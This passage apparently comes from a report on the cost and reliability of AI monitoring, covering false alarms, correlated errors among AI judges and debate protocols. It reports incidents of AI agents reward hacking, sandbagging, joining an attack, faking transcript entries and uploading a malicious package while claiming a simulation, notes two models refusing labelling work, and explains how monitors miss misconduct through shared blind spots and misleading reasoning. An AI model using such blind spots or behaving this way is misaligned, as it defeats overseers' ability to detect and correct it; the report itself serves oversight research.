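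If a similar probe watched the agents in the reference workload and passed on 5.5% of transcripts, as Anthropic's did with its traffic, the ten-cent readings would cost $5,500 a day. The overhead ratio would fall from 10% to 0.55%. Falling token prices would take a little over a year to cut the daily bill by as much if they fell 13-fold a year, and almost six years if they fell 40% a year.

The drawback of that saving is that the stronger monitor never reads most transcripts. A company can accept this for a well-defined problem, such as AIs helping people make weapons, because it can train the probe on plenty of examples. If it wants to know whether its agents are doing anything wrong, a cheap first stage may miss kinds of misconduct it wasn't trained to detect. A capable model then has to read much more of the text, so the price per token matters again.

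Some gaps in coverage have had little to do with methods or prices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests, but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. In the month after it disclosed the July incidents, it extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. Token prices can't have fallen much in a month, so the company could probably have afforded this earlier.

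The Hugging Face breach is a similar case. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is OpenAI's judgment of its own system, but if it is right, one reading by an existing monitor would have been enough to warn the team.

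### False alarms

Once monitors cover everything, someone has to deal with what they flag. Hall and Thompson tested how much misbehaviour AI monitors catch when they wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts. They used MALT, a METR dataset of transcripts from frontier models working on test tasks, in which people had labelled misbehaviour. They reran METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had already used, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

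The best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Every monitor agreed with the human reviewers about one reward-hacking case, in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work so that every submission passed. The sandbagging result may not carry over to real incidents, because researchers typically produced those examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning.

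Hall and Thompson also tried two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to do the labelling. A different prompt might have worked, but a company could run into this problem however little the tokens cost.

When most transcripts are harmless, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that one in 10,000 transcripts in the reference workload is bad and that the monitor catches 98% of the bad ones. Each day, it would flag 98 of the 100 bad transcripts, along with about 50,000 harmless ones (5% of 999,900). Reviewing all the alerts at 15 minutes each would take about 12,500 hours a day, the work of more than 1,500 full-time reviewers.

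The same monitor can be very useful or nearly useless depending on how common the problem is.

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | False alerts per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 490,000 | 25,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 49,500 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 50,000 | 510 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 50,000 | 51,000 |

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs when it tested three open models on three agent benchmarks. At those rates, nearly every flag is correct, so good results on such data are weak evidence of how well a monitor would perform when only one run in a million contains a sabotage attempt.

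Companies can use much stricter settings than 5%. Anthropic's internal monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, and its latest weapons classifier flagged 0.05% of traffic. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the reference workload would produce about 500 false alerts a day, or five for every real one if the monitor still caught 98% of bad transcripts. It would probably catch fewer, since a stricter threshold also misses more bad transcripts. Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested did not look feasible for jobs where catching nearly every case is very important.

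Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in the tasks it trains its models on, such as ways to pass by cheating. A person had to rule on every flagged task, so a cheaper monitor that read more tasks would have made the reviewers' queue longer. Anthropic says that by spring 2026, flaws were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept bad tasks in training for longer. This kind of mistake seems even more likely when only one alert in 500 is real.

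### Sending flags to another monitor

A company can have further monitors check the flags before people see them. If a second monitor with the same accuracy read the 50,000 flagged transcripts, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave 96 real alerts and 2,500 false ones. A third such monitor would leave 94 real alerts and 125 false ones, which would take about 55 person-hours a day to review. At ten cents a reading, the two extra stages would cost only about $5,300 a day.

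This leaves room for much more thorough checks near the end. Investigating the last 219 alerts at METR's cost of roughly $300 per transcript would come to about $66,000 a day, less than the first reading of the whole workload. If token prices fell 13-fold, the cost would drop to about $5,000 a day. Cheap inference could save a lot of human work if people trust the investigations enough not to repeat them.

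The calculation depends heavily on the monitors making unrelated mistakes. If a tenth of the first 50,000 false alarms looked suspicious to every monitor, 5,000 would remain however many stages the company added. Rereading the same text may not settle these cases, because a transcript might show an agent deleting a database without showing that its operator had approved the deletion. A later stage would need to look up the approval, which a monitoring agent with access to company records could do.

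### Counting instead of catching

Hall and Thompson found the monitors much more promising for estimating how common a problem is. For this the company doesn't need to know which flags are real. If it knows the monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate, it can correct for the errors:

share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a monitor with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate reads a random 10,000 transcripts and flags 6% of them. The estimated share of bad transcripts is (6% − 5%) ÷ (98% − 5%), or about 1.1%, give or take half a percentage point. The readings cost $1,000, and nobody has to review the 600 flagged transcripts.

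The method works badly for rare problems. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, the monitor flags 5.009% of transcripts instead of the 5% it would flag if none were bad. The company would need an extremely precise estimate of the false-alarm rate to notice the difference. If the true rate were 5.1% and the company assumed 5%, it would overestimate the number of bad transcripts about twelvefold. Reading more transcripts wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from the assumed rate, not the sample size.

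Comparing two versions of an agent is easier than judging a single run. If the monitor wrongly flags harmless transcripts from both versions at the same rate, those errors cancel out when the developer subtracts one version's flag rate from the other's. The developer could therefore learn fairly cheaply whether a change in training had reduced reward hacking from 3% of runs to 1%, even if the monitor were too unreliable to establish that any particular run involved it. But the two versions may write differently enough to change the false-alarm rate, so people would need to label some transcripts from each to check.

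### When the agent has to wait

A monitor that reads finished transcripts can't stop the harm they record. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that in later tests, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents.

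Checking every action can cost far more than reading the finished transcript. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. A monitor that reread the record from the beginning before every action would read 5.05 million tokens, which costs about $5 for a run in which the agent's own work cost $1. The monitor can avoid most of this cost by keeping what it has already processed. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe read Claude's reply in batches as Claude writes it, and their probes need to store only a running score from one token to the next. Probes add very little waiting time, so they are particularly useful for live checks.

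False alarms also do more damage when they stop an agent's work. If each action has an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 4.9% chance of being interrupted. In the reference workload, that would be almost 49,000 interrupted runs a day. At 5% per action, more than 99% of harmless runs would be interrupted at least once. Reviewing several planned actions together costs less, but *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that monitors distinguished good plans from bad ones best when they reviewed only one or two actions at a time.

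Many problems leave time for a slower check. Henry quotes OpenAI as saying that the security team would have had more than a day to respond before the Hugging Face breach. A monitor that took an hour to read each transcript could therefore still have helped. A company can reduce delays and interruptions by making agents wait only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or publishing software, and checking everything else afterwards.

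## Do many monitors catch what one monitor misses?

Once a company can afford to have a monitor read every transcript, further price cuts let it have several monitors read each one. This helps more when the monitors miss different things. Tests of AI judges suggest that current models make many of the same mistakes, so adding similar monitors soon stops helping.

### What extra monitors add

If two monitors each miss 20% of bad transcripts, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same transcript 20% of 20% of the time, or 4%. Five such monitors would all miss only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If the reference workload contains 100 bad transcripts a day, one monitor misses 20 a day, while five together miss about one a month. That improvement could be worth the added cost of $500,000 a day instead of $100,000.

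Now suppose that 5% of bad transcripts get past every monitor, perhaps because the damage shows up only in a file that the transcript doesn't include. Each monitor still misses 20% overall, but now only part of that is bad luck. For *k* monitors,

share missed = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*^*k*

Here *b* is the fraction of cases in the shared blind spot, and *q* is the chance that a monitor misses a case outside it. If *b* is 5%, each monitor has a 20% miss rate when *q* is 15.8%.

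| Monitors | Missed if errors are unrelated | Missed with a 5% shared blind spot | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | $100,000 |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | $200,000 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | $300,000 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | $500,000 |
| 50 | almost none | 5.0% | $5 million |

The second and third monitors are still very useful. But if token prices fell tenfold and the company replaced its five monitors with fifty for the same money, it would catch almost nothing more. The table also assumes that bad transcripts land in the blind spot by chance, which won't be true if an attacker aims for it.

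### How many flags should it take?

If any one monitor can raise an alert, adding monitors increases false alarms. When five monitors each flag 1% of harmless transcripts, and their errors are unrelated, the group flags 4.9% of those transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵). Fifty such monitors would flag 39%.

The company can require more than one flag instead. The table compares the rules for five monitors in the reference workload.

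| Flags needed | Missed if errors are unrelated | Missed with a 5% shared blind spot | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 49,000 |
| Any 2 | 0.7% | 5.3% | 980 |
| 3 (a majority) | 5.8% | 7.9% | 10 |
| All 5 | 67% | 60% | almost none |

When monitors share a blind spot, requiring two flags looks much better than requiring one, because it removes 98% of the false alerts and raises the miss rate only slightly. As in a cascade, though, false alerts that all the monitors share will remain under any rule.

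Some approval systems also use the any-one rule. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studied committees of models that accept a piece of database code only if every member accepts it, so any one member can block it.

If monitors give suspicion scores, the company can average them. Five scores of 45 out of 100 produce no flags at a threshold of 50, but five moderately suspicious scores may be a good reason to look. Averaging the scores and setting the threshold at 40 would catch this case. Averaging can also hide a problem that only one monitor spotted, since one score of 95 and four of 5 average only 23. Averaging works best when the monitors differ mostly by random noise.

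Any of these groups should also be compared with a single monitor set to be more sensitive. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Five monitors that together flag 4.9% of harmless transcripts are worth their cost only if they catch more misbehaviour than one monitor tuned to flag the same share.

### How much do models' mistakes overlap?

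*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces.

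A monitor that resembles the worker can also miss the worker's mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a more accurate model from another family 67%.

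Researchers often express overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges err on exactly the same cases. The total can't exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*, however many judges the company adds.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not have raised that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, whereas unrelated errors would have produced less than one such pair in the whole set. The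 panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Across four datasets, the more reliable methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would have achieved.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and an answer counts as wrong if it differs from the most common answer among 100 people. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the overlap, because on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

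Newer models seem to share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.41 independent votes. The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so their ten votes were worth 3.5 independent votes.

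The example with a 5% blind spot also has a correlation of 0.21. If monitors with a 20% miss rate had a correlation of 0.56 instead, and a shared blind spot were the only cause, about 12% of bad transcripts would get past any number of them. Picking the better of two responses is different from spotting sabotage, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

Ignoring the overlap can also mislead a developer comparing two versions of an agent. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 response pairs, with ten votes on each pair. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

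The number of effective votes can be misleading. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the correct answers so that some judges failed on the same cases. The majority's decisions became less reliable, but the measured number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A company is therefore safer counting the bad cases that all its monitors miss.

### Repeats, new prompts and other models

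The simplest way to get another opinion is to run the same monitor again. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that taking the majority verdict from repeated runs improved accuracy, especially when judging coding agents. Once the random variation had averaged out, more votes did not help, because the judge made the remaining errors consistently.

Even removing random variation can be expensive. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge needed an average of 11 runs for its majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching its verdict over 50 runs. Eleven readings of the reference workload would cost $1.1 million a day, more than the agents' own work, and would only give a stable version of one monitor's opinion. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked models to predict the results of companies' experiments comparing two versions of a product,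 and found that sixteen votes from one judge were worth only 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones.

Changing the prompt or sampling settings doesn't seem to help much either. When Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options or made the models' answers more random, the nine judges were still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94.

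The evidence for the common recommendation to use monitors from different companies is weak. In Kohli's test, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) checked five judges from three providers against human votes on 4,000 chatbot comparisons and found no gain from confirming one good judge's conclusions with another.

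Even different kinds of model make some of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that a decision model, which is not a language model, had confidently got wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. One possible reason is that the human labels departed from the answers that the written criteria clearly supported, in which case any judge given those criteria would tend to make the same "error".

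Mixing strong and weak models gives more independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group was right more often, 71.3% of the time against 68.0%. A company has to look at accuracy as well as independence, because a monitor that guesses at random is fully independent of the others but useless.

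### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how these problems arise with a large budget. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated for six days at OpenAI's premises. They describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and some 700 of them joined the attack.

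The three investigators delegated most of their analysis of the 1,300 transcripts to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents. They had the model search the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages. OpenAI supplied the $400,000 in model credits.

The AI analysts did well on questions whose answers the investigators could check. When asked to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, they found the exact action in 93 cases. They also helped build a method for estimating when each action took place, and its median error was about 12 seconds when the investigators tested it against known times.

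They were much less reliable at judging what an agent was trying to do. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often took on the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's report didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval "from the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job.

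The second reading made the account worse. Both analysts and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, which may have increased the overlap.

Asking a different question worked better than having another monitor answer the same one. Some agents had learned to fake entries in their own transcripts to show a different command or result from the real one. An early search for deception missed this. The investigators noticed it in follow-up work and searched specifically for tampering. That search found at least 96 affected transcripts, but it missed several cases they already knew about.

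The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. If an agent produced a convincing fake, every monitor reading that transcript would start from the same false record. More readings wouldn't help, but a record the agent couldn't alter, such as a network log, might.

The investigators had enough money for many readings, but they ran out of time. Even if the transcripts averaged five million tokens, reading them all once at $1 per million tokens would cost $6,500, so $400,000 would cover about 60 readings. GPT-5.6 Sol probably cost more than $1 per million tokens. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, though no team of people could have done the job in six days.

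### Monitors that accept an agent's excuses

Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested its monitors on the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model kept writing in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

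The company's monitor for finished transcripts accepted this explanation and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Running the original monitor five times would probably have added little, because every run would have included the same misleading text.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript would have made the monitor miss another incident, in which an internal research model broke into an outside system and then wrote in its reasoning that it had noticed the harm. The monitor flagged that reasoning but none of the actions or results. To catch both incidents, a company would need to run the monitor on each transcript with and without the reasoning, and raise an alert if either run flagged it.

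Anthropic also tested the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, its coding product. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident that the transcript monitor missed, but only 7% of the research model's actions in an incident that the monitor caught. Together, the classifier and the monitor covered all three incidents tested. This is encouraging, but three incidents are very few, and Anthropic doesn't use the classifier in cybersecurity tests because it flags so much there.

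### Which second monitor gives the most independence per dollar?

Activation probes use evidence that isn't in the transcript. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that combining a probe with a text monitor could beat either alone, even when the text monitor was the weaker of the two. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a small text classifier together did substantially better than two text classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the small classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three had learned from the same kind of data.

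The table gives rough costs for adding each kind of monitor to one full reading of the reference workload. It assumes that a small model costs one cent a transcript and that the company already runs the worker and has trained a probe.

| Added monitor | Extra cost a day | Evidence on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Same model again | $100,000 | Sixteen votes worth 1.9 to 2.6 |
| Same model, reworded prompt | $100,000 | Little or no gain |
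| Another frontier model | About $100,000 | Three votes worth 1.41 |
| Small open model | $10,000 | Error correlation of 0.07 with frontier models, but less accurate |
| Same model, reasoning removed | Up to $100,000 | Flagged an incident that the full reading missed |
| Activation probe | About $5 of arithmetic | Less correlated with a text classifier than a second text classifier was |

The probe gives by far the most independence per dollar. Its main weakness is that it is trained on labelled examples, so it can miss the same things as the people or models that labelled them.

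Small models are a cheap way to add independence among monitors that read text. Going from one frontier model to three would add 0.41 of an effective vote and cost an extra $200,000 a day, while adding five small models to a group of six frontier models would add almost two effective votes for $50,000. For misconduct that small models can't recognise, having a strong model do a second reading without the worker's reasoning seems a better use of money than having another frontier model read the same text.

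A company can test this on its own monitors by running them all on known bad transcripts and counting the ones that every monitor misses. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items, so running the monitors would cost very little. Finding the transcripts is the hard part, because at least one monitor has already caught any case that was flagged. The company also needs cases from other sources, such as employee reports, outside investigators or people who deliberately try to get past the monitors.

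## Do longer debates and deeper breakdowns of a question give better verdicts?

Monitors that read the same transcript tend to miss the same things, so adding more of them soon stops helping. A company could instead have models debate the work in front of a judge, or break a hard question into pieces that a weak judge can handle. Both methods can use almost any amount of computation. But in experiments so far, one good critique has given the judge most of the benefit, and extra rounds have helped mainly when the judge was very weak.

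### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, each pointing out flaws in what the other has said. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Developers train both models to win.

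*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a piece of software. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value. The model defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The critic disputes one step, which relies on a software library, and the model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the code.

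The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a finished answer can supervise problems in a class called NP. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with the same abilities can supervise any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate. PSPACE is probably a much larger class, containing every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes.

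For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to a billion. One debater, Alice, states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime.

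The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. They wrote that debate with real models and people depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and that only experiments can settle this.

### One path or the whole tree

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which also breaks a hard question into easier ones, but answers all of them and combines the results. If every question splits into three, ten levels of splitting produce 59,049 questions at the bottom. Even if the price fell 13-fold, the yearly rate that Roodman and Bye measured, the same budget would cover only about 2.3 more levels.

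A debate follows one path down the same tree, because the debaters discuss only the sub-question they disagree about. The table assumes 1,000 tokens per turn or answer and a price of $1 per million tokens. It also assumes that debates have two turns per level and that each speaker rereads everything said so far before every turn.

| Levels | Questions in the full tree | Cost of answering them all | Cost of debating one path |
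|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 364 | $0.36 | $0.05 |
| 10 | 88,573 | $89 | $0.19 |
| 20 | 5.2 billion | $5.2 million | $0.78 |

Developers using iterated amplification don't build the full tree either. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes how a person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the two working together. They then repeat the process with the improved model. The researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that each repetition in effect makes the imitated tree deeper.

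Training each model on the previous one's answers costs far less than building full trees. If each training example needs three sub-answers and one combined answer, generating the answers for ten rounds of 100,000 examples costs about $4,000, compared with $8.9 million for ten-level trees for 100,000 questions. However, each model can also learn the previous one's mistakes.

### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

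*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a serious problem with debates that follow only one path through an argument. When people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. Quick tests show that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but don't reveal what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none at or above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring RSA-2048. Splitting the range further doesn't help.

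Barnes and Christiano also describe how a dishonest debater can defend a wrong answer to an ordinary question. The debater keeps adding plausible subclaims, each with about a 50% chance of being true given that the answer is wrong. After enough of them, several are probably false, but nobody knows which ones. The judge can't simply distrust long and complicated arguments, because honest ones can look the same.

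If the debaters don't know where the flaw is, they lose the advantage of following one path. If one of the 59,049 answers at the bottom of a ten-level tree is wrong and the debaters choose paths at random, they need about 177,000 debates for a 95% chance of reaching it. At 19 cents each, that costs about $34,000, whereas answering every question in the tree costs $89. Barnes and Christiano similarly conclude that if there is enough computation to check that many steps, both debaters might as well write out their arguments in full and have a model look for flaws.

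Random checking works much better for robust arguments, which reach the wrong conclusion only if many of their steps are wrong. If a wrong conclusion would require at least 1% of the bottom answers to be wrong, checking about 300 random paths gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer. For a 20-level tree, those debates would cost about $230 instead of $5.2 million.

### Two attempts to fix the problem

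*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The honest debater then needs only a little more computation than solving the task takes, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. A person makes a small, fixed number of judgements, however long the argument is. For a legal contract, this could mean showing a human rater a few sentences.

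The length of the written argument can still be a problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's reasoning may be short even when the version a person could check is far too long to produce. Cheaper inference helps directly, because the same budget buys a longer argument. A million steps of 1,000 tokens each cost $1,000 at the reference price, and the same money would buy 13 million steps if the price fell 13-fold.

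The judge would have to read very little of a long debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one debater writes down the result of every step in a computation and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge needs to read at most log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps. But this result assumes all-powerful debaters, so the opponent can always find the error.

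Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, is meant to handle hidden flaws without writing everything out. A prover breaks the question into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They break that subclaim down the same way, and continue until they reach one a person can judge. The prover gains when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more when the error is bigger.

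If one of three subclaims is false and neither model can identify it, the estimator can give each a one-in-three chance of being false. A dishonest prover then gains little, because it can't determine which estimates are too high or too low.

An honest prover wins only if its argument is stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the chance of the conclusion changing is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a small number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being right, ρ is 100. The protocol rejects some correct arguments because errors in too few of their subclaims could overturn the conclusion.

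The estimator may also need far more computation than the prover. For a fixed risk of a wrong answer and questions of a given size, the upper bound on its work grows in proportion to

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *d*² × ρ^(2(*d* + 1))

where *q* is the number of subclaims per step and *d* is the number of levels. With ten levels, the last factor is about 55 if ρ is 1.2, but about 4 million if ρ is 2. In the second case, a 13-fold price cut buys fewer than two extra levels. These are worst-case figures, and real models may need much less. The theory is also still changing, as a July 2026 revision had to fix an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

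| Protocol | What an honest debater needs | What a dishonest debater may have | What the human judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited computation | Unlimited computation | Judges the last disputed point |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Enough computation to write out the full argument | Unlimited computation | Makes a fixed number of judgements |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest prover | A stable argument whose subclaims it can answer | Unlimited computation | Judges the last subclaim |
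| Prover-estimator debate, honest estimator | More computation than the prover | Limited computation | Judges the last subclaim |

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They show that a judge can check a single model's work if the result couldn't be changed by errors in a small share of the human judgements it relies on. If the result would survive errors in 1% of those judgements, the judge needs to spot-check only on the order of a hundred of them. This doesn't work for every computation, because some results depend on every judgement being right. Like prover-estimator debate, the method therefore works best on robust arguments.

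### Does a critic improve the judge's verdict?

Experiments in 2024 gave mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about the text, and they helped more when the debaters used the most persuasive of several candidate arguments.

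*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks. Debate gave better verdicts than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate was not clearly better than letting the judge answer alone.

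Part of debate's early success may therefore have come from giving the judge information it lacked. A monitor reading a full transcript already has most of what a critic could quote, so for monitoring it matters more whether a critic helps a judge that can see everything.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. On a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. Where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points.

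Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In one critic–judge pair where debate didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, as it started summarising the argument instead. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but a company could cheaply test its own critic and judge on cases with known answers before paying for debates.

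More computation doesn't seem to explain debate's gain over a single consultant. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues doubled the computation by using two independent consultants, but this didn't close the gap with debate because the judge needed a critic rather than a second advocate.

People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same.

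Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The human judges improved more than either model, but even after debate they were much less accurate than both models had been before it. Adding more AI judges to a panel did not significantly improve its verdicts, which fits with AI judges making many of the same errors.

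Debaters can also mislead human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters exploited a cognitive bias. Judges who looked for inconsistencies sided with these debaters in 25% of verdicts, while the other judges did so in 63%. The first group gave only eight verdicts, so the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that people might judge better if they were told to check particular points instead of relying on a general impression.

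### How many rounds help?

Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. On the three pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether they saw only the critic's opening or the full debate. One independent critique therefore provided nearly all the benefit with less compute.

Most other tests of extra rounds use debate without a judge. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the majority answer becomes the final one. These tests can show whether discussion improves answers, but not whether a weak judge can supervise a strong model.

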